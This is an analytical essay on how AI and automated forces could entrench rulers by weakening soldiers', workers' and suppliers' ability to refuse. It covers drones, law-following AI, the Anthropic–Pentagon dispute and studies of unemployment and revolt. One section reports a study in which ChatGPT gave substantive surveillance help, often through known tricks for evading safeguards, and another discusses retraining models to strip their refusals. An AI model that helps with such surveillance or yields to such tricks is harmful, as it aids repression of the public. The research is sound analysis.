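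Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and police and needs 60,000 of them to control the country. The government could lose control if more than 40% refuse orders. If machines take over two-thirds of the work, it needs only 20,000 people and could keep control even if 80% refused. The remaining soldiers and police would know this, so they would think the government less likely to fall and be more likely to obey. Automation could therefore reduce defection even among people it doesn't replace.

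A government could automate its armed forces without planning repression. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states toward automated forces, since a country that relied on human soldiers might lose a war. A democracy could build such a force for defense, and a later leader could use it against the population.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about dictators, who need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. Those supporters can abandon the dictator if they are dissatisfied. Completely loyal drones and robots would make many of them unnecessary. Both arguments depend on the ruler really controlling the machines. If hackers, the manufacturer or a disloyal commander could take over the force, the ruler would face the danger of a coup instead of a mutiny.

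### What machines do already

Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people still direct most of the drones. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only flying drones and ground robots, which soldiers controlled from a distance. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said it had used a corresponding number of operators.

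Software is reducing the number of people needed to operate drones. It can steer a drone through the last part of its flight after a person has picked the target, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian officers said in 2025 that one system let three people run a group of three drones, a job that would otherwise take nine. That is still one person per drone, before counting mechanics. Larger aircraft need more people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including those who maintained it and analyzed its video.

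AI has probably replaced more human work in intelligence than in shooting. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites reports that the American military's Maven system had incorporated a language model to search and summarize intelligence. The US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran but said that people made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

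Police have mostly used remote-controlled machines. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot. In 2022, Israel installed remotely operated guns at two places in the West Bank. The guns could fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and had software to help track targets. In 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers, some of whom flew kites to try to bring the drones down.

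Shooting into a crowd from a roof, as Iranian forces did, is probably easier to automate than making an arrest. A machine that can fire at anyone in a square doesn't need to search an apartment, put a struggling person in a van or guard a prison. A government that wanted to replace its police might therefore, for some time, find killing easier to automate than ordinary policing, and it would still need people to make the arrests that usually follow a revolt.

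These examples may understate what the most advanced forces can do, since armies keep their newest systems secret. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that, during contract negotiations in the winter of 2025–2026, the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Later models may do better.

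### Operators, technicians and suppliers

If the machines that replace soldiers need operators and mechanics, those people could refuse orders instead. How well this check works depends mainly on how many of them a government needs. A force of 10,000 drones with one operator each would need 10,000 operators, a small army. If one person could supervise 100 drones, the same force would need 100 operators at a time. A government with 100,000 soldiers could find several hundred willing operators even if 99% of the soldiers would refuse.

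The operators would also be under less pressure from the public. Protesters in Leipzig and Cairo talked to the police and soldiers in front of them, and some in Cairo climbed onto the tanks. Protesters can't approach an operator in another city this way. An operator may be disturbed by seeing the results up close on video, but a supervisor can monitor the operator just as closely.

Technicians have a different kind of power because they can sabotage a system without openly refusing orders. A deliberate software fault may look like an accident. But a working system could keep running for weeks without its technicians, and the fighting in Iran reached its height in two days. Governments may also start using AI to write and check the software. Sabotage could still make a long campaign difficult, especially for a country that imports its machines and lacks the skills to repair them.

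Suppliers can refuse to work with a government before a crisis begins. Google helped start the Maven project in 2017 but left in 2019 after its employees protested. Hussain notes that the project continued without it. A supplier's refusal matters much more if the government has no good substitute, or if every substitute comes from a country with the same objections. A foreign supplier may not object at all, just as France was willing to protect some disreputable African governments through its guarantee.

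Operators, technicians and suppliers can currently check a government by refusing to cooperate, because machines such as drones need many of them. This check would probably shrink faster than the number of drones grows, since better software is meant to let fewer people control more machines.

### Weapons in the hands of resisters

Resisters can buy drones too, which bears on an old argument that democracy depends on the rifleman. According to this argument, rulers had to take account of ordinary men once masses of them with guns could defeat an armored elite, and autonomous weapons could reverse this. The history fits the argument only loosely, because infantry had ended the dominance of the mounted knight by about 1500, centuries before most men in Europe could vote. Even so, the argument is useful for thinking about drones, because what matters is whether they favor the side with the most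 people or the side with the most factories.

Myanmar's civil war is one of the best tests so far of whether cheap drones can help an armed resistance. After the military seized power in February 2021 and shot peaceful protesters, thousands of young people took up arms. They converted commercial and agricultural drones to drop small bombs. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies used many such drones in an offensive that captured more than a hundred military posts within weeks. The drones helped lightly armed groups defeat soldiers in fortified positions, which riflemen alone had attacked only with heavy losses.

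The military then caught up. It acquired large numbers of drones and jammers, many of them from China, formed its own drone units, and began conscripting young people in 2024. China also pressured the ethnic armies along its border. In 2025 the military retook several important towns. It had more money than its opponents and could import equipment openly, while they had to smuggle it. Drones seem to have given the resisters an advantage for a year or two and then helped both sides.

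Syrian rebels also used homemade drones in the offensive that overthrew Assad. In both countries the drones belonged to armed groups that already held territory and had workshops and places to train. Drones would be much less useful to a crowd outside a parliament. A protest movement that flew armed drones would give the police a reason to fire and would lose many of the people who join only peaceful marches.

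Machines may not make governments invulnerable, because controlling a hostile population is harder than winning a battle. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan could destroy almost anything they could find, but still struggled to govern. A mass uprising can force a government to occupy its own country. Robots can guard a road, but they are not obviously better than soldiers at persuading people to accept the government, run its offices and stop planting bombs.

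That reasoning assumes the government wants something from the population. A government that depended only on mines, data centers and automated factories could try to guard those places and ignore everyone else. People nearby could still attack pipelines and power lines, so the government would need either their acquiescence or a willingness to kill or expel them. Human soldiers have sometimes refused such orders, but machines might not, so a ruler's need for legitimacy would protect people less if the ruler was sufficiently ruthless.

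### Whether AI systems would refuse

Automated forces could perhaps be designed to refuse some orders. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors have proposed "law-following AI," meaning AI agents designed to refuse seriously illegal actions even when their owners order them. They are particularly concerned that governments could otherwise use AI agents as perfectly obedient henchmen. If the law required such agents in police forces and armies, refusals designed in advance would replace the soldier's discretion.

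Some developers have written similar rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It directs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It covers Anthropic's general models and allows for specialized ones that do not fully fit it. The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, ruled out using them for persecution or mass surveillance.

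Tests suggest that such rules don't yet work well for surveillance. Hussain sent ChatGPT 110 surveillance-related requests between March and May 2026 and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests made in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used known tricks for getting around safeguards. Some answers began with a refusal but then supplied detailed instructions or working code.

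Hussain chose the requests to explore what ChatGPT might produce, so they aren't a representative sample, and these figures don't measure how often it complies in general. Some of the requests could also have been ordinary technical tasks. Face-recognition software for several cameras could serve a factory or a secret police force, and the model often has no way to distinguish the two. While a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what he is doing, an AI system may write one part of a surveillance program without any information about its purpose.

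A company can also catch misuse by monitoring how customers use its models. Hussain cites OpenAI's report that in February 2025 it banned accounts it linked to China. OpenAI said the accounts were using ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media. It could do this because the accounts used its own service. A government that had a model's weights could avoid such checks by running the model on its own computers, and it could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

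Even if an AI model reliably refused orders, its refusal would work differently from a human one. Soldiers vary, so a third of them might refuse during an uprising, and the ruler can't know beforehand which third. Copies of one AI model would tend to refuse or obey together. A shared refusal could stop a whole automated force at once, which a mutiny by a few soldiers would not do. But a ruler could also test the model in thousands of simulated uprisings, which East German officials could not do with their forces in Leipzig, and retrain or replace it until it obeyed.

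An AI system's refusal is therefore a useful check only if the ruler can't change the model without other people noticing and objecting. Outside audits and divided control over training might provide that protection. A developer's own rule isn't enough by itself, because the developer can change the rule or train another model for the government.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

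In 2026 the US government punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of its model, Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to a California court's order. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

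The Pentagon replied that such decisions belong to the government. According to Fox News, a spokesman said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none of them would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

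Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the label while it considered the case |
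| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one |

The appeals court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear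 the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The case shows that a supplier can refuse, but that its refusal may achieve little. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in a contract. The California court found that the company could not enforce them technically, could not directly see how the military used Claude, and had no secret access to the model once the military had installed it. If the government had broken the contract, Anthropic might never have known. Claude's refusals were not much of an obstacle either. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

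Anthropic had some leverage. The government banned contractors from using Claude but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Pentagon officials kept negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing possible uses of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Refusal would have had more effect if other companies had taken the same position. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other companies come to believe this, fewer of them will refuse in the future.

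There is also a serious argument against giving suppliers this power. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says that a company can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and a company with less attractive aims could use the same veto against an elected government. A soldier's right to refuse covers only unlawful orders, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that might be legal. But a government that wants to use AI against its own people may be able to change the law first, and a promise to obey the law would then not protect them.

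## Studies of work, income and revolt, applied to labor displacement

Losing their jobs to machines could make people readier to revolt, because they have less to lose, but also easier for a government to ignore, because they can no longer strike. No study has measured both effects together. Research on why people join armed groups is relevant to the first effect, and research on which protest movements arise and succeed is relevant to the second.

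### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Guerrillas and paramilitaries fought in Colombia for decades. The country exports both coffee, which takes many workers to grow, and oil, which takes expensive equipment but few workers to produce. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) uses this contrast to study how income affected violence in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. World prices change mostly for reasons unconnected with any one town, so Dube and Vargas tested whether a change in a commodity's price affected violence more in the towns that produced more of it.

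Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths, relative to other places. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas. By contrast, a 137% rise in the price of oil between 1998 and 2005 led to an extra 14% rise in paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities, where local governments had more revenue to steal.

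Dube and Vargas explain these results with two effects. When wages fall, workers give up less by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect). When there is more wealth to seize, fighting pays better (the rapacity effect). They used satellite images to help rule out the idea that coffee farmers had brought in the drug war by switching to coca. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the pattern of oil.

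Colombia's armed groups competed with farms for workers. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) cite reports that paramilitaries paid regular wages above the legal minimum. Some former members of the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, said they had received no salary, but the food and clothing it provided could be enough reason to join in hard times.

The draft also contains a model, adapted from the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, which suggests that AI could produce both effects at once. Suppose there are L workers, the wage is w and capital earns C in total. If F people take up arms, they seize a share s(F) of all income. This share grows with their number, but less than proportionally. People join until fighting pays the same as working, which happens when

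F = s(F) × (L + C ÷ w).

The number of fighters therefore rises when capital earns more or wages fall. Suppose 100 workers each earn a wage of 1 and capital earns 50. If the share that fighters can seize is 1% times the square root of their number, about 2 people take up arms. If AI triples capital's income and halves the wage, 16 people do. But if AI also guarded property, and this cut the share that a given number of fighters could seize by three-quarters, only 1 person would take up arms, fewer than before automation. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how making revolt harder could outweigh a much stronger motive for it.

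The coffee result probably applies outside Colombia. *Civil War and Commodity Price Shocks* (2020) reexamined Bazzi and Blattman's multi-country dataset and disagreed with their interpretation. It found that falling commodity prices cause civil wars to break out in sub-Saharan Africa and in larger countries in several other regions. The effects tended to be strongest for farm, forest and fishery products, and were not significant for oil, gas or minerals. *Oil Price Shocks and the Onset of Civil War* (van der Windt, 2009), a preliminary paper, also found no link between one-year changes in the oil price and the start of civil wars. So there is better evidence that lost income helps armed groups recruit than that new wealth attracts violence.

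Even the coffee result depends on armed groups already operating in Colombia. A coffee picker who lost his income there could join an organization that would feed and arm him. An Ohio office worker who loses a job to AI has no such organization to join, and AI surveillance could make one harder to start.

### Unemployment and insurgent attacks

Governments fighting insurgents often pay for job programs because they believe men with jobs are less likely to plant bombs. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) tested this belief in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. It compared local unemployment surveys with military records of attacks on government and allied forces in more than 500 districts and provinces. The Iraqi records alone covered 148,546 attacks.

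The paper found that attacks tended to be less common when unemployment was higher, the opposite of what the job programs assume. This result adjusts for lasting differences between places and for national trends. The evidence is only moderately strong for Iraq and Afghanistan separately, but the combined data from all three countries make it very unlikely that higher unemployment went with more attacks. The size of the effect is doubtful. For Iraq, the paper links a rise in unemployment from 10% to 11% with a fall in attacks of about three times the average rate, which is impossible in a typical district because attacks can't fall below zero.

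Violence destroys jobs, which alone should have made unemployment and attacks rise together. Berman and colleagues consider several reasons why they did not. Poor people may sell information more cheaply, so the army can buy more tips. Checkpoints and walls may stop both insurgents and trade. Insurgents may also prefer to fight over prosperous areas, or people may join a cause only once they can feed their families.

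To help choose between these explanations, the researchers checked how often attacks on troops killed bystanders. Insurgents usually try to avoid this because it gives people a reason to inform on them. In Iraq about 92% of attacks killed no civilians, but in densely populated districts this share fell as unemployment rose. The Philippine data showed a similar pattern in the later years. Perhaps insurgents under pressure had switched to methods safer for them but less precise, such as bombs that go off automatically. That would fit either cheaper information or tighter security. The American troop surge of 2007 can't be the whole explanation, because the relationship in Baghdad was already strong in 2004 and 2005.

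These results are more compatible with the Colombian ones than they seem. Coffee prices changed for reasons unrelated to the conflict, so the Colombian study is better evidence of the effects of lost income. In Iraq, the army's actions could have affected both jobs and attacks. The insurgents may also not have been short of recruits. If Fearon and Laitin are right that as few as 500 guerrillas can keep a war going, a rise in unemployment would matter less to a rebel group than civilians informing on it to the army.

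Labor displacement might therefore help a government find its opponents. People who have lost their income may be willing to report an organizer for a small reward, and their tips could help police check what a surveillance system had flagged. But unemployment in the Iraqi districts averaged about 10%, so the study provides little evidence about a society in which most people have no work.

### A program for former fighters in Liberia

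The best evidence on whether work itself keeps men out of armed groups is a randomized trial in Liberia. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, studied more than 1,000 men, mostly former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered a randomly chosen group several months of farm training and counseling, followed by tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the program ended, men who had accepted the offer were farming more, earning about $12 more a month, and spending about a fifth fewer hours on illicit work, though few had given it up completely.

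During the study, war broke out in neighboring Côte d'Ivoire and recruiters came looking for Liberian mercenaries. Men in the program showed less interest than men outside it. Some had not received all their supplies and were expecting a later cash payment instead. These men cut back most on illicit work and dealings with recruiters. The shortage was not part of the experiment's design, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but it suggests that expecting future money restrained the men more than being busy did.

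If so, a government might be able to restrain displaced workers without finding them jobs, because a monthly payment that it could cut off would give them something to lose. Basic income is usually proposed to protect people from automation, but it could also make them easier to control if officials could withhold it from protesters. The Liberian evidence is only suggestive here, because the men were deciding whether to fight for pay in a foreign war, not whether to resist their own government.

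### Factory workers and the power to strike

Unarmed campaigns are more likely to begin in countries where manufacturing makes up more of the economy. Butcher and Svensson (2016), in *Manufacturing Dissent*, found this in data on campaigns worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and on major protests in Africa from 1990 to 2009. They argue that such economies have large social networks that the state depends on economically, which makes unarmed resistance more feasible.

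According to Peace Science Digest's *Manufacturing Dissent*, a summary of the study, factories draw people of different origins into cities, and unions connect them. These workers can pressure the government by stopping work. Poor ethnic groups that are cut off from the wider economy have close ties among themselves but little of this leverage, and are more likely to turn to violence. The results were weaker in Africa than in the world as a whole.

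*Economic Backwardness and Social Tension* (Brunnschweiler and Lujala, 2017) found that relative economic backwardness made unrest more likely, especially unarmed unrest. To separate cause from effect, it used measures such as the speed of mail and the price of telegrams around 1900. Both this finding and the link between manufacturing and unarmed protest could be true if people in poorer countries have more reason to protest and factory workers are better able to. Manufacturing would then measure workers' leverage as well as development.

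Who takes part in a campaign also affects what it achieves. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded the social makeup of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes led to democracy more often than other movements did. Countries with no mass movement also democratized less often. The result for industrial workers held up in nearly every robustness check, while the evidence on the middle classes was mixed. In a piece for PRIO, they add that movements made up almost entirely of peasants rarely led to democratic reform.

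They also contrast Tunisia's Arab Spring uprising, which involved a broad coalition that included organized labor, with Egypt's, which drew mainly on urban middle-class professionals. Tunisia became a democracy and Egypt's army took power, but the two countries' armies differed at least as much as their protesters did. After 2021, President Kais Saied dismantled much of Tunisia's democracy, and the country's unions did not stop him.

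Burkina Faso offers a more direct example of labor's leverage. When the presidential guard seized power in September 2015, the trade unions immediately called a general strike and used their networks to organize resistance across the country, according to Peace Science Digest. The coup collapsed within about a week. The strike was not the only cause, since the regular army had also marched on the capital.

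Industrial workers might help a movement win because strikes are costly, because unions are good at organizing, or because workers want democracy more than others do. *Pillars of Protest*, a report for Norway's aid agency Norad, argues that some groups both have more power over a regime and want democracy more, and that broad coalitions can reach several sectors the regime needs. Jacobin's *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle* (2019) summarizes a study that attributes 150 years of democratic progress to changes in class struggle.

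The effect of AI depends on which of these reasons is most important. If the main one is the cost of a strike, workers lose their influence as soon as machines can do their jobs. If it is organization, unions and professional associations could keep mobilizing people for some time afterward, although a union whose members no longer share a workplace would probably shrink. The statistics can't separate the two, because industrial workers in the twentieth century were usually both organized and able to stage costly strikes.

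### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already get most of their income without relying much on their people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found that the larger oil exporters were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere, and found support for three explanations. Oil governments taxed people less and spent more on keeping them content, so people demanded less say in government. They also spent more on their security forces. And oil brought wealth without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that seem to favor democracy.

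Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. They collected much longer historical records and followed each country over time. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the pattern changed in the 1970s, when governments in many countries took control of their oil from foreign companies, which had previously received much of the money. They found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980.

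Oil also seems to prevent unarmed campaigns, but only when it brings in a lot of revenue. *Curving the Resource Curse* studied 142 country-years in which such campaigns began in autocracies between 1945 and 2013. Its coefficients imply that oil and gas revenue of $7 a person raises the odds of a campaign by about a third, though this rise is uncertain. At $1,000 a person, the odds are about a third of what they would be with no revenue, and at $10,000 about a sixteenth. The effect was slightly stronger after 1980, which supports Andersen and Ross. The article also cites research showing that campaigns in countries with more oil revenue fail more often and disband more readily when the government uses force.

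In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning to AI. They argue that companies and governments invest in people's education, health and safety largely because they need productive workers and taxpayers. If AI did the work instead, that reason would be much weaker. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate entry-level jobs first and then work upward. They recommend both spreading AI tools that make ordinary people more useful and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their leverage.

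Comparing AI to oil is useful, but AI differs in ways that could make the resource curse weaker or stronger. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government would have to tax their profits and might have to bargain with a few owners instead of millions of workers. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to democracy would be greatest once the government controlled the income directly. But citizens might gain little from a government that depended on a few AI companies, because the owners' interests could be very different from theirs.

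Oil can also leave a state weak. Van der Windt describes Fearon and Laitin's argument that rulers with oil don't need to build a bureaucracy that reaches every village to collect taxes, and so have less control of their territory than their wealth suggests. AI would instead increase rulers' control if it gave them both money and surveillance.

Existing institutions matter too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even in an autocracy, a feasible revolt can make a ruler with oil revenue spend money on the public, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict. Oman's Sultan Qaboos began building roads, schools and clinics after taking power in 1970, while his army was fighting a rebellion in the south.

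### Where displacement stands in late 2026

So far, AI has displaced few workers compared with what the argument requires. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend.

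The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off.

Labor's share of income has fallen further. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share was about 58% in 1970, and most of the decline came long before today's AI systems, so AI can explain only a small part of it.

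Experts disagree about how far displacement will go. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find that even among people who expect AI to change the economy without overturning it, some foresee partial automation and others expect AI to replace nearly all human work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define the extreme case as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They say this has not happened yet, but they expect labor's share of income to fall steeply if it does.

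Their model helps to show why partial and full automation would affect strikes so differently. Let H be the mental work that people do and A the work that AI does. If AI can replace people in every task, one version of their formula for the combined amount of mental work is

(½√H + ½√A)².

The table shows what would happen if everyone stopped work, with H set at 1.

| Amount of AI work (A) | Mental work lost in a general strike | People's share of the pay for mental work |
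|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 100 | 17% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1% |

If even one essential task still needs people, a strike by the people who do it would stop the economy, however much AI there was. Labor's share of income is therefore a poor guide to its leverage. The share could fall to 10% and a small group of workers could still shut down the economy. Everyone else would then depend on that group's willingness to strike for them.

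### Backlash and the physical needs of AI

Some writers expect job losses to cause political violence. Wilkins's Futurism article *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode Into Violence?* reports an argument by the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage that AI is creating conditions that have led to such violence in the past. His concerns include job losses, surveillance, and data centers that companies force on small towns. As executives hire bodyguards, he expects attackers to choose easier targets, such as researchers, local officials and the substations that power AI companies' buildings. Someone has already firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

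Isolated attacks like this are plausible even under heavy surveillance, because a person acting alone holds no meetings and sends no messages that the police could detect. But they are a poor substitute for popular resistance, because an arsonist can't negotiate on the public's behalf. Wilkins also calls mass unemployment from AI a major "if". Neither the Colombian nor the Iraqi evidence supports a simple rule that more unemployment brings more revolt.

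So far, the political reaction to automation has mostly come through voting. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites research showing that automation has raised support for anti-establishment parties on the right, even where governments paid benefits to people who lost out. To find out why, Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About three-quarters of workers valued their jobs mainly for something other than pay, such as purpose, companionship or status. A fifth said they would keep working even if offered 120% of their salary to stay home.

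The link between expecting AI to harm one's industry and believing that the political system is "rigged" was especially strong among people who valued their work for these other reasons. So payments to displaced workers might not remove their grievance. However, the survey measured opinions at one time and does not show whether anyone would join a strike or revolt.

A common reply to the argument about lost leverage is that people can withhold things AI will need, such as electricity, chips and data centers. Growiec and colleagues expect the supply of computers and robots to become the main limit on growth. Electricians, grid operators and chip workers could then have the kind of power that miners and dockers once had. Towns could also refuse permission for new data centers, as long as courts and local governments still worked.

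A strike by a small group of workers can threaten a government. In the fall of 1978, Iranian oil workers, who were a tiny part of the workforce, shut down most of the country's oil production, which helped bring down the shah a few months later. The government depended on oil, and although it could bring in soldiers to guard the fields, it could not easily replace the people who ran them.

Saudi Arabia had faced the same danger earlier, and it banned strikes after oil workers walked out in 1953 and 1956. A government that relied on AI could do the same, or it could pay its few essential workers very well, watch them closely and train replacements. A small group is also easier to buy off than a whole working class, and its members may have little in common with people who have lost their jobs. The Iranian oil workers struck as part of a mass movement, so their example doesn't show that a few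 well-paid technicians would start one.

The leverage also varies with what people withhold. Cutting off electricity would stop a data center as soon as its backup power ran out, but would probably hurt the public too. Cutting off new chips would take years to have its full effect, because existing chips would keep working. Much of the world's most advanced chip production is in Taiwan, and the most advanced machines for making chips come from the Netherlands. For most countries, then, foreign companies and governments are best placed to stop the supply of chips, and they may want something quite different from what the country's citizens want.

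## Scenarios and expert judgment on entrenchment

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to members of their own regime rather than to popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted how authoritarian leaders left office between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and constitutional changes such as elections. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 leaders whose exit he could classify. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. If AI made popular resistance impossible and changed nothing else, it would prevent only about a fifth of these removals.

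### How rulers and regimes fall

Frantz and colleagues found a shift from coups to protest in how dictatorships collapse, and the same shift appears in how individual leaders fall. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted every kind of exit from office. Coups fell from almost half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10% in the last decade of the data, while revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War ended.

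Removing a ruler doesn't necessarily give the public any more say. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by its rules, formal or not, about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. After Islamic extremists killed Egypt's President Anwar Sadat, for example, the regime continued because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. Regimes outlasted their leaders about half the time, and more than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy.

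How a ruler falls also matters for whether democracy follows. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45% of successful revolts but only 10% of successful coups. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. The two findings are compatible because Geddes and colleagues count uprisings, coups and invasions together as force. Countries where rulers agree to hold elections may already have been readier for democracy.

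So if popular resistance stopped working, dictators would probably still fall, but mostly in ways that do little for the public.

### Whether fear of the public moves insiders

Svolik's count may understate the effect of popular resistance, because insiders often turn on a leader when they see large protests. Erich Honecker resigned as East Germany's leader nine days after the big Leipzig march of October 1989. He cited poor health, but according to *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer 2018), his colleagues had pushed him out because they feared his hard line would drive them all from power.

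Croissant and colleagues studied 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which police could not contain a mostly peaceful mass protest and the ruler's survival came to depend on the army. The totals below come from their list of cases.

| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence on protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused to fight or sided with protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
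| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case too recent to tell) |

Even when the army attacked the protesters, 12 of the 19 rulers lost office within a year, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. In Poland in 1970, soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' revolt, but the Politburo then removed the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. Ten of the 13 rulers in cases before 2000 fell, compared with only two of six since then, and one of those two was Qaddafi, whom armed rebels and NATO defeated.

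All 40 cases involved mass protest, so they can't show how often insiders would have acted without it. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (Johnson and Thyne, 2018) compared coup attempts with and without protests from 1951 to 2005 and found that protests made attempts more likely, especially when the protests were peaceful or near the capital. One reason may be that plotters don't know whom they can trust. In the model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, a protest gives all of them the same public evidence that the ruler is weak, making it easier to act together. The effect of protests on coups was stronger in countries with free media, as the model predicts. A state that prevented or hid protests would therefore also make it harder for insiders to plot.

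Nobody knows how many of the 205 insider removals depended on public unrest. The table shows how much longer rulers would last without popular resistance under three assumptions. It starts from a ruler who would last seven years with popular resistance in place, roughly the average time before an autocrat's ouster according to Geddes and colleagues, and assumes the other dangers stay constant.

| Insider removals that depended on unrest | Removals due to the public, directly or not | Expected time in office without popular resistance |
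|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 9 years |
| A quarter | 37% | 11 years |
| Half | 54% | 15 years |

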